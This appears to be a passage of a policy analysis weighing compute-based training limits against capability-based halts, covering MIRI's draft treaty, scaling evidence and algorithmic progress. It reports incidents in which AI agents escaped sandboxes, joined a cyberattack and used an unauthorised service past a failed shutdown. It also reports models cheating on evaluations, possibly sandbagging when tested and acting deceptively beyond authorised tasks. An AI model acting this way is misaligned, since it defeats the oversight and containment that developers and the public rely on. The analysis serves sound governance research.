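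The opposite worry is that a dangerous system might need far less than 10^24 FLOP. Barnett, who also helped write the MIRI draft, says a training limit works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and whatever developers can train below the limit stays harmless. Algorithmic progress could make both conditions fail. Barnett thinks control through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Scher and colleagues also concede that the agreement would fail if a new approach to AI succeeded with much less computation than current methods need.

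Lowering the threshold is only a partial remedy, because smaller clusters can break a lower limit. Koopmanschap and Barten find that as the cluster needed to break the limit shrinks, detecting hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail. Scher and colleagues say they would consider cutting the cluster limit from 16 H100-equivalents to 8, though they already expect 16 to be difficult to enforce.

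The exemption for existing models carries a risk that grows with delay, because it covers every model developers train before the agreement takes effect, however much compute they use. In August 2026, Barnett still considered existing systems safe enough to leave running. But he counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help to develop a directly harmful successor, even if it could do little damage itself. Once such a model exists, a ban on new training is no longer enough, and governments would also have to monitor the chips that run it, which may be only a few in a single cluster.

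## Why halt on inputs instead of measured capabilities?

The people who want a halt are worried about what AI models can do, so it would seem natural to halt when tests find a dangerous ability. MIRI would prefer that too, and chose compute because of timing. Its argument, which Barnett develops in more detail, goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody knows what a model can do until its developer has done some or all of the training.
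2. Once a dangerous model exists, it may be impossible to contain it, or to prove that its developer has deleted it.
3. Developers can estimate the compute for a training run before it starts.
4. Therefore only a limit on inputs can act in time.

The premises are mostly right, with some exceptions that matter. The conclusion is stronger than they justify.

### What can developers learn before training ends?

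Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout training and can test any of them. Anthropic's 2023 policy required such tests. A capability limit could therefore stop a run partway. But a checkpoint from pretraining has had no post-training, so testers have to guess how capable post-training could make it or do some post-training themselves.

Forecasts from smaller runs could give a warning even earlier. Developers can predict a large model's loss this way quite well, but specific abilities are harder to predict. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, trace part of the difficulty to how multiple-choice tests are scored. A model gets a question right if it gives the correct option a higher probability than any wrong one, so the score also depends on how probability is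 spread across the wrong options. Suppose that, as a model grows, the probability of the correct option rises from 30 to 40 percent while that of one wrong option rises from 25 to 45 percent. The larger model gets the question wrong even though it gives the correct option a higher probability than the smaller model did.

This explains only one common type of test, and Schaeffer and colleagues hope it will lead to better forecasts. For now, Barnett is right that nobody knows before training what abilities a system will have.

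But anyone who sets a compute limit at 10^24 FLOP is also making a forecast, because they are predicting that models below that point will be safe without knowing anything about the particular model. Poor forecasting may be a good reason to set a limit low, but it doesn't show that compute predicts danger better than small trial runs do.

### Why are capabilities getting harder to measure?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the time horizon on METR's mostly software-related tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models. It also reported that capabilities were getting harder to measure.

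One reason is that a test can rule out a dangerous ability only if models still fail it. The tasks behind METR's original measurements mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026), so METR needed longer ones. Longer tasks are expensive because people must also do them to establish how long they take. A LessWrong post, *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost over a million dollars.

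If the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about tenfold in a year, to some 270 hours. The same exercise would then take 27,000 hours and cost over $8 million. A company that spends far more than that on a training run could afford it, but the delay is harder to avoid. Someone working full-time needs nearly seven weeks for a 270-hour task, and by then the time horizon would have grown by another third.

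Capabilities are also hard to measure on tasks without a checkable answer, because people have to judge the results. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). This is some evidence that the models still lacked an ability they would need to automate AI research. But it rests on the opinions of a few experts, which a company facing a halt would have a strong incentive to dispute.

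A low score can also mislead, because a test shows only the minimum a model can do. Testers may not find the prompts, tools or fine-tuning that would bring out an ability, a problem known as incomplete elicitation. Models may also recognise that they are being tested, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as increasingly common, and might then deliberately do badly. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it had an AI system review the model's reasoning and concluded that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, though it caught the model cheating many times. OpenAI also answered a checklist meant to show whether the results could be misleading. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) warns that extending this approach to much stronger models will take considerable work.

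Even an accurate score is hard to turn into a limit. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that benchmark scores can rank models but can't show how far apart they are, so a small rise in score might reflect a huge gain in real ability or almost none. For a task such as making scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero could be transformative. A regulator who orders a halt at 60 percent on a benchmark therefore has to guess what a model with that score can do outside the test.

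Most of these problems lead testers to miss abilities, which is bad for a rule that lets training continue until a test finds danger. They are less damaging to a rule that forbids further training until tests have ruled out danger, because weaker tests would then lead to more halts. The second rule is still based on capabilities, so bad tests alone are not enough reason to switch to compute thresholds.

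### Could anyone contain a dangerous model?

Barnett argues that deleting a dangerous model would not resolve the problem, because its developer could not prove to other countries that no copy remained. Ordinary training spreads copies of the weights over many chips and saves checkpoints. The weights of the best openly released models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Even tamper-proof logs would not rule out a hardware attack to extract the weights, and the developer would be best placed to carry one out.

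Restricting a model's use is also much harder than restricting its training, because a model that needed 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may need only a few to run.

This reasoning is most convincing when applied to rival states. If a company finds a dangerous ability in an unreleased model, it can contain the model in practice by no longer running it and keeping the weights secure, even if it can't prove this to a foreign government. The premise also applies only to models dangerous enough for a single leak to matter, and Barnett doesn't count existing models among them.

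Still, OpenAI lost control of its own models during tests more than once in 2026. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that in July thousands of the company's AI agents got out of their sandbox, a closed-off environment for tests, and hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

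OpenAI tightened its security in August, but on 20 September it happened again. An agent working on an information-search task, with no permission to use the internet, found it could reach a service that looks up web addresses and used it to send queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed. The run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*.

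OpenAI stopped the agents both times, so they were far from impossible to contain. But the incidents show a weakness in any capability limit. A developer has to run a model to test it, and testing a dangerous enough model could cause the harm the limit is meant to prevent.

### Is compute the only thing people know in advance?

Developers can estimate a training run's compute before starting it. MIRI points out that this makes them less likely to accidentally violate a compute limit than a capability limit, which they could cross without noticing. However, compute is only loosely linked to danger.

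But developers also know before a run starts how the previous model did in tests, how well they protected its weights and whether their safeguards worked. A government could forbid the next run until the previous model had passed. Measured capabilities would then trigger a halt before training.

Such a rule would fail if the next model were far more capable than the last. To reduce that risk, the government could also limit each new model to, for example, four times the effective compute of the last model that passed. This is also an input limit, but it rises as models pass their tests. So the argument from timing supports some limit on inputs, but not necessarily a fixed one such as 10^24 FLOP.

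Barnett's reason for caution also applies here. There are no clear points of no return, and people may recognise a dangerous threshold only after passing it. Smaller steps make a bad surprise less likely, but a developer could still follow a model that passes its tests with one it can't control. How much weight this deserves depends on how suddenly dangerous abilities appear, which nobody knows.

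### What do mistakes cost under a filter and under a halt?

A critic can accept most of the premises and still reject a compute halt, because compute is a poor guide to how dangerous any single model is. A limit would stop a developer whose large model would have been harmless, and it would permit a dangerous model from a developer with better methods and less compute. Using compute only as a filter to select models for closer review leads to the same two errors, but they do less harm.

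| Mistake | With a filter | With a halt trigger |
|---|---|---|
| A harmless model is above the threshold | The developer spends time and money on reports and tests, then carries on | Nobody trains the model, the public loses its benefits, and nobody finds out that it was harmless |
| A dangerous model is below the threshold | The developer may skip the tests, but regulators can still examine the model on other grounds | The developer can train it legally, while the ban on larger runs imposes its full cost without preventing the danger |

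Halting a harmless model because it is above the threshold can mean losing large benefits. While calling for limits on superintelligence, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, listed faster scientific discovery, treatments for diseases and defence against cyberattacks among the things AI already helps with (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). A halt would give up whatever the next models could add, including any help with making AI safe.

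If a dangerous model falls below the threshold, the direct harm may be the same under either system, but a halt also loses the benefits of all the models it stopped. A halt can also make dangerous models below the threshold more likely, because developers who can't use more compute have a stronger reason to use what they have more efficiently. MIRI's draft treaty is meant to prevent this by restricting research and monitoring training runs from 10^22 FLOP, and the monitoring gives inspectors a second chance to notice a dangerous model. A halt with only a threshold would lack these protections.

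A simple calculation shows what would justify a halt despite these costs. Suppose a planned run has a probability p of producing a dangerous model that would do harm H, and otherwise produces a harmless model with benefit B. A halt prevents both. With a filter, the developer catches and contains a dangerous model in time with probability q. Leaving aside the cost of the tests, the halt is better if

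p × (1 − q) × H > (1 − p) × B.

If p is 1 percent and q is 90 percent, the harm has to be more than 990 times the benefit to justify a halt. But if nobody can contain a dangerous model once it exists, even perfect tests come too late, so q is zero and the harm only has to be more than 99 times the benefit.

People who fear human extinction, as MIRI does, will say the harm far exceeds either multiple. On that view, the case for a halt holds even if p is very small, but it is harder to say where the halt should begin, because the same reasoning could also forbid small runs. Anyone who defends a particular threshold has to argue that p is negligible below it, which is a claim about capabilities.

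### Fixing the number in advance

Compute limits also make it harder for a company to argue its way out of halting, regardless of how well they track danger. A company deciding whether to halt may already have spent a fortune on the model, and its rivals may be about to overtake it. Under that pressure, it can easily find reasons to continue. Pre-specification means setting the exact condition for a halt before that pressure arises, and a numerical limit leaves little room for argument about whether the condition has been met.

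A capability threshold defined in words can leave room for disagreement about whether it has been met, as Anthropic's current policy shows. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the policy counts progress as dramatically accelerated if Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI automating that research, not from more compute or other inputs. Anthropic wrote in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal opinion, thought that Anthropic had already crossed it.

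Cotra's evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had unusually deep access to the company and still found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders can't easily settle the question. A dispute about whether a planned run will exceed 10^24 FLOP would be much narrower. Estimates might differ by 30 percent, and people might disagree about which operations count, but nobody would have to work out what caused a trend.

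The drawback is that negotiators choose the threshold when they know least about the models it will govern. The EU's threshold was out of date within three years, though an error in it could do little damage because it served as a filter. MIRI says that it isn't committed to its own figures and that its draft allows for changes. A threshold that may be wrong needs such a provision, but a company or country that wants to continue development could then lobby for a change.

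Tests can also be specified in advance, and naming the test and the score would remove much of the vagueness in Anthropic's definition. But developers could train models to do well or badly on a test they know, and METR's experience suggests that a test may soon become so easy that it no longer distinguishes between strong models.

### What led companies to stop in 2026?

OpenAI twice paused the training of its most capable models in 2026, both times because of security failures. The first pause began in late July, after the attack on Hugging Face, and lasted two weeks. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also shifted resources towards safety.

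OpenAI announced the second pause on 25 September, five days after the agent had reached the public chatbot. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and running them with tools, so for a time it was not measuring their capabilities. Kahn reports that OpenAI would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and doing more red-teaming. It would not resume training the model involved, and planned a new training run with better alignment, meaning that the model should behave more as its developer intends. The company expected to need more pauses as the technology developed, according to *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, a news report in Norway's Teknisk Ukeblad.

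OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). The company had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October (The News International, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*, 2026). The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026).

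Test results did stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but the tests concerned alignment rather than capability, and they did not stop a training run. Stopping the release worked in this case, but it would come too late for a model that is dangerous before release.

OpenAI did not cite compute as a reason for either pause or for shelving the model. The closest thing to an input measure was its decision in August, mentioned by TechSpot, to keep its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold. Size helped determine which run had to wait, but OpenAI kept it on hold because of the Hugging Face attack. "Largest planned" also depends on a company's own plans, unlike a fixed number of operations.

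MIRI's limit would have prevented all these incidents, since OpenAI could not legally have trained models of that size. It would also have prevented everything useful the models did. OpenAI's remedies were much narrower, and the September escape showed that the first had not been enough.

In a joint statement on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the September pause had brought a real competitive disadvantage, according to *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and show that their safeguards are adequate before each step up, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits would apply to what models can do, possibly measured by how well they predict text, rather than to the resources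 that go into them.

Anthropic came closer to what supporters of an input limit want, because it stopped before training. On the same day, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Landymore reports that the company mainly wanted to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, and that no specific incident prompted the delay. A developer can therefore halt before training without a compute limit if it judges that it isn't ready. But Anthropic made that judgement itself, and an outside inspector would find it much easier to count a run's operations than to decide whether a company's security and alignment are good enough.

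## How closely does training compute track capability and risk?

An inspector can count the operations in a training run, but the count indicates how dangerous the model is only if four things are true: more compute lowers the model's loss, lower loss raises its scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks), higher scores mean more ability in real work, and more ability means more potential for harm. The evidence is very good for the first of these and weaker for each later one.

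The errors at each step also compound, so the correlation between compute and harm can be weak even when the correlation at each step is fairly strong. Suppose the correlations at the four steps were 0.95, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. If the relations are linear and the errors at each step are unrelated, the correlation between compute and harm is the product of the four, about 0.3. These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured all four.

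### From compute to test scores

With algorithms and data held fixed, compute predicts loss reliably enough that developers plan large runs around the forecast. It predicts results on individual test questions much less reliably. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five model families, with 70 million to 13 billion parameters, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. Models within a family share most of their design, so they differ mainly in compute. For each question, the researchers calculated how closely the models' results followed their training compute.

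Researchers tested how closely compute tracks performance on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. They first used the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, which is the measure closest to loss. For about 90 percent of the questions, this measure's correlation with compute was above 0.75. That share fell to 40 percent when they considered only how the model divides probability among the listed options, and it fell again when they marked each answer simply right or wrong. The correlation weakens because the probability of the wrong options also shifts, and these shifts don't cancel out when testers average over many questions.

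The largest model in the study took about 10^23 FLOP to train by the 6ND rule, which is a tenth of the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. The study explains why the link weakens, but its models are too small to show how weak it is for the leading models of 2026.

Compute does better at predicting overall ability. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) uses two measures of overall ability for 38 language models. One is a statistic that captures most of what a model's scores on different benchmarks have in common, and the other is the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers. Among frontier models, compute accounted for more than 91 percent of the variation in each measure.

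However, a "frontier" model here is one that no model with less compute outscored. This leaves out every large model that did badly for its size, so the fit looks tighter than it would for all 38 models.

Pimpale and colleagues also tested how well compute predicts scores on individual benchmarks. They fitted a curve to older models and used it to predict the scores of newer ones. The typical error was 10.2 percentage points when they predicted from compute, 14.6 from release date alone, 8.0 from Elo ratings and 6.8 from the summary statistic. Compute is therefore informative, but a model's results on other tests predict its benchmark scores better.

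Release date predicted frontier models' benchmark scores better than compute did in two-stage forecasts, which first predict a summary measure and then the benchmark score. The best method based on release date had an error of 8.2 points, compared with 10.5 for the best method based on compute. The exact ranking of the methods is uncertain because there were few frontier models to test them on.

A legal threshold would probably track capability somewhat less closely than these figures suggest, because it would count the operations a developer actually uses. Pimpale and colleagues instead adjusted each model's compute to the least that could have reached the same loss, because developers often train small models on more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends.

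Meta's Llama 3 models come close to testing the effect of compute with algorithms held fixed. Meta released eight text-only versions, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, within eight months of 2024. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow fitted a trend to their benchmark scores and extended it to GPT-4.5, which OpenAI pretrained with about ten times GPT-4's compute. GPT-4.5 matched or exceeded the trend. This suggests that adding compute still improves performance when little else changes, though the evidence comes from one family of models and one extrapolation.

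### Models of the same age

But much else differs between companies, even among models released within a few months of each other. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. GPT-4 scored about 126 at its release in March 2023. The table lists Epoch AI's ECI scores and training compute estimates for models from two short periods of 2025. The last column gives Epoch AI's confidence labels, which show how far off each compute estimate may be in either direction.

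| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI score | Compute accurate to within a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February | 3.8 × 10^26 | 137.6 | 10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February | 3.3 × 10^25 | 141.8 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3, updated | March | 3.3 × 10^24 | 137.1 | 3 |
| Grok 3 | April | 3.5 × 10^26 | 139.1 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April | 2.2 × 10^24 | 133.0 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Scout | April | 4.1 × 10^24 | 130.5 | 10 |
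| Grok 4 | July | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.1 | 30 |
| Qwen3-235B, updated | July | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145.0 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | August | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 | 30 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August | 4.9 × 10^24 | 140.6 | 3 |

Training GPT-4.5 took about 115 times as much compute as training DeepSeek-V3, and GPT-4.5 scored half a point higher. Even if both compute estimates are off by the most their labels indicate, GPT-4.5 still took nearly four times as much. Meta released the two Llama 4 models in the same month, and the one trained with more compute scored lower, although the margins of error on their scores overlap.

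Models trained with more compute generally score higher. In the spring of 2025, the two models trained with over 10^26 FLOP beat both Llama 4 models by at least four points. But a developer with better methods could make up for a hundredfold difference in compute. This is consistent with the scaling laws, but a legal limit would apply to every developer, regardless of their methods.

Compute estimates for closed models should be used carefully as evidence. When a company publishes too little information, Epoch AI sometimes infers a model's compute from its benchmark scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Using them to test whether compute predicts benchmark scores would be circular. Estimates can also change a lot. An older Epoch AI list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, below the 10^26 threshold in California's law, while the newer figure is well above it.

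### GPT-5 and its larger predecessor

GPT-5 is the best-known exception to the pattern that more compute produces a better model. Released six months after GPT-4.5, it scored 12 points higher and used about a sixth of the compute by Epoch AI's central estimates. The error ranges are too wide to establish which model used more, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that GPT-4.5 very likely did. OpenAI was short of time and got more from improving the post-training of a smaller model than from another enormous pretraining run.

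If these estimates are right, a halt at 10^26 FLOP would have stopped OpenAI from training GPT-4.5 but not the much stronger GPT-5. However, Epoch AI counts only the final training run. It thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included.

GPT-5 may have been a temporary exception, since Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship to use more compute again. But it fit a wider pattern in which the largest models were often not the best. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models were trained with less than three times GPT-4's compute, while the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year.

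An overall score can also hide differences in particular abilities, and a regulator worried about cyberattacks would care more about a model's coding ability than its ECI score. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer for its article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model. Claude 3.6 Sonnet, the common nickname for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scores three points below GPT-4.5 on the ECI.

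### From test scores to real work

Benchmarks use tasks that testers can set and mark, and ordinary work is messier. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the organisation gave six models real tasks from its own work in November 2026. None met the standard it expects of an employee, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on its index. This evidence comes from one research organisation, but it suggests that a very high benchmark score can overstate what a model can do unaided.

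That is only mildly reassuring, because an attacker may need less reliability than an employer does. Someone looking for a software flaw can discard a hundred failed attempts and use the one that works.

Benchmark scores can also understate a model's ability. Pimpale and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a simple set of tools and a limit of 50 messages, and it solved about 33 percent of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified. The best public system built on the same model, with the same training compute, solved 62 percent. The difference came entirely from how people set the model up.

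### From ability to harm

The last step has the least evidence. Al Ramiah and colleagues contrast AI with aviation, where long experience of accidents lets engineers quantify risk. Catastrophic AI failures have no such record. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from an AI company, draws a similar contrast with doctors' low-birth-weight thresholds, which have a clear, well-evidenced relation to harm.

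There are still good reasons to expect more capable models to be more dangerous. Heim and Koessler point out a more capable model is more useful to someone who wants to misuse it. People will also use it more widely and rely on it more heavily, so its failures will matter more. But two equally capable models can carry very different risks if, for example, one company keeps its model behind a monitored service and another publishes the weights for anyone to modify.

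Specialised biology models are the clearest exception to the general link between compute and risk. A model trained on DNA or protein sequences might help someone design a pathogen without being trained on law, history or computer code, so it needs far less training than a general model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists small specialised models with dangerous capabilities among the limitations of governing AI through compute. Epoch AI searched for biology models above 10^25 FLOP and found none.

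President Biden's reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models reflects officials' concern and doesn't prove that any particular model is dangerous. But it shows how little a general compute limit would do about the risk from biological models. At the speed and utilisation assumed in MIRI's draft, an unregistered cluster of 16 H100s would reach 10^23 FLOP in about 73 days. The draft requires approval for such a run but doesn't ban it.

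A government could set a lower compute limit for models trained on biological data. Inspectors would then have to know what data a model is trained on, which a general compute limit doesn't require. None of this is a strong objection to MIRI's proposal, which aims to prevent superintelligence rather than every dangerous use of AI.

### Hooker's critique and the reply

Sara Hooker, who headed Cohere's research lab at the time, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Hooker's view that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", so fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

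Cohere says that compute alone doesn't determine capability, because better data, new model designs and improvements after pretraining also raise performance. It also says that capability alone doesn't determine risk, because risk also depends on the training data, the safety work and the setting in which people use the model. Cohere adds that fixed thresholds give developers a reason to stay below them instead of making their models safer.

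Hooker's examples of small models beating large ones somewhat exaggerate how poorly compute tracks capability. Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, which has over 22 times as many parameters, but Meta trained the smaller model on far more text. Epoch AI puts Llama's training compute at 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Falcon was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, so the 6ND rule gives about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, only about five times as much. Falcon was also about seven months older, so part of the difference in performance came from progress over time. The comparisons from 2025, such as GPT-4.5 with DeepSeek-V3, support Hooker's first claim better.

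Heim and Koessler accept many of Hooker's facts but think Hooker misunderstands what the thresholds are for. They argue that a rough correlation is enough for a filter that only leads to closer tests, and that other rules can cover some of the small dangerous models it misses. Writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind reached much the same conclusion in 2025. They called compute an increasingly unreliable guide to capability but thought it could still help identify models that deserve scrutiny, because the strongest abilities would probably keep appearing among the models that cost the most to train.

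That is a good answer as long as the filter remains selective.

### How many models are above the thresholds?

Nobody outside the companies knows how much compute was used to train the strongest models of 2026. Epoch AI's index has scores for Claude Fable 5 (161.0), GPT-5.5 Pro (161.3) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (155.1), but no estimates of their training compute. In September 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4's, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year, one completed in July 2026 would have used around 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

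The 2026 models with compute estimates are mostly Chinese, with openly released weights. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 149.7, almost the same as GPT-5, with an estimated 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That is just under the EU's threshold of 10^25, though the estimate could be off by a factor of ten. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.4 with about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had listed 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP and could not rule out 22 more. Far fewer have passed 10^26 FLOP. The first in its data was Grok 3, in February 2025. Epoch AI has since published estimates above 10^26 for GPT-4.5, Grok 4 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4. Beyond these estimates, there are only projections. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80.

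*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projects about 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a range of 103 to 306, and about 81 above 10^26. A regulator could probably handle 165 notifications, but exceeding the 10^25 threshold would no longer mark a model as unusual.

### Is a rough correlation enough for a halt?

Heim and Koessler's reply depends on examining each model further, which a halt doesn't allow. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) similarly defends compute thresholds for duties such as registration, which have little downside, but says that rules preventing the deployment of certain models need careful cost-benefit analysis and criteria that can change over time. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) is stricter, arguing that compute is too imperfect a proxy to define when a risky activity may go ahead.

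Al Ramiah and colleagues would nevertheless use compute to trigger a pause, calling it a "pragmatic, albeit indirect, proxy". Their position is easier to defend than it first appears, because the safety of a halt depends on the most capable model that developers can still train under the limit, not on whether compute ranks models correctly. A halt that also blocks large models that disappoint, such as GPT-4.5, restricts more than it needs to but is no less safe.

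By that standard, a limit of 10^25 FLOP would have achieved little in the summer of 2025. Qwen3-235B used less than half that compute and scored 145.0, only five points below GPT-5 and two below Grok 4. Some of the best small models may owe part of their ability to training on the output of larger ones, so the best scores below the limit might have been lower under a worldwide halt.

A limit of 10^24 FLOP would probably have held models further back. Google's Gemma 2 9B, trained with 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP, scored 119.4 in June 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130.0. Few developers were trying to get the most out of so little compute, though, so a better model may have been possible under that limit, and a halt would give developers a strong reason to try to build one.

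## How fast does algorithmic progress weaken a fixed limit?

A limit of 10^24 FLOP stays fixed, but developers learn to get more out of each operation by improving network designs, training methods and data. Researchers measure this algorithmic progress by how much the training compute needed for a given capability falls in a year. At a rate of 3×, developers next year will need a third of this year's compute. MIRI used that rate when it drafted its treaty, but later estimates run from about 2× to 60×. A capability that now takes a hundred times the permitted compute would come under the limit in nearly seven years at 2×, and in just over one year at 60×.

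### From a rate to a number of years

Suppose a capability needs C operations today, the limit is T operations, and the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year. The capability fits under the limit after

t = log(C ÷ T) ÷ log(r) years.

If C is 10^26 and T is 10^24, the gap is a factor of 100. Algorithmic progress of 3× a year closes it in log(100) ÷ log(3), or about 4.2 years. At 10× a year it closes in 2 years, and at 60× in about 1.1.

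The limit then fails in the two stages Barnett warns of. Developers can first train the model legally under the limit, and later someone can train it on a small cluster that nobody monitors. The table follows the example through both stages, taking the small cluster to be the 16 H100s that MIRI's draft lets anyone keep unregistered, running at the speed the draft assumes.

| Compute needed falls from 10^26 to | Training time on 16 H100s | Years at 2× | Years at 3× | Years at 10× | Years at 60× |
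|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 years | 6.6 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 73 days | 10.0 | 6.3 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 7 days | 13.3 | 8.4 | 4.0 | 2.2 |

If algorithmic progress runs at 3× a year, about two years pass between when the capability first fits under the limit and when a hidden cluster could reproduce it in ten weeks. At 60×, governments would have only seven months to react. Barnett also thinks algorithmic progress is almost impossible to reverse, whereas states could fix a flaw in chip monitoring.

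### Drawing lines through the most efficient models

In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho of Epoch AI describes two common ways to estimate the rate of algorithmic progress. One is to pick a capability level, such as a benchmark score, and find the first model to reach it, then each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. On a graph of compute against release date, with compute on a logarithmic scale, these models form a falling line whose slope gives the rate.

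MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Scher, the draft treaty's first author, did this for models from 2023 to 2025, using compute estimates from Epoch AI and capability scores from an index that averages ten benchmarks. It calculated a separate slope for each capability level. The median was 16× a year, and an average weighted by Scher's judgement was 57×, which the title rounds up to 60×.

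As a check, Scher compared two Chinese models, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The newer model came out seven and a half months later, used about a tenth of the training compute and did better on benchmarks. Its compute was also below a 10^24 FLOP limit, which the older model exceeded several times over.

This method usually bases each line on a handful of models, so one odd model can change the slope a great deal. At one capability level in Scher's data, the line falls about 30,000-fold a year. Excluding that level would lower the weighted average from 57× to about 25×.

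The estimated rate of progress also depends on the performance level a researcher picks. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu found that the compute needed to recognise images with 60 percent accuracy halved every 7.7 months, or about 3× a year. For 88 percent accuracy, near the best anyone had achieved, it halved every 0.67 months, which would be about 250,000× a year.

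A wasteful first model can make later progress look faster than it was. The updated DeepSeek-V3 came out a month after GPT-4.5 and scored about the same, so a trend line through the two would show a 115-fold efficiency gain in a month, but no such advance took place. Errors in the compute estimates don't cancel out, because a model whose compute is underestimated looks like an efficiency record and is included in the trend, while one whose compute is overestimated is usually left out.

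### Fitting a statistical model

The other approach is to fit one equation to all the models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues did so in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), using about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. They extended the Chinchilla formula for loss:

L = E + A/(q_N × N)^α + B/(q_D × D)^β.

The added terms, q_N and q_D, stand for how efficiently developers use parameters and data. The researchers assumed that both grow exponentially over time. If both double, a model with half the parameters and half the tokens reaches the same loss. By the 6ND rule, it needs a quarter of the compute.

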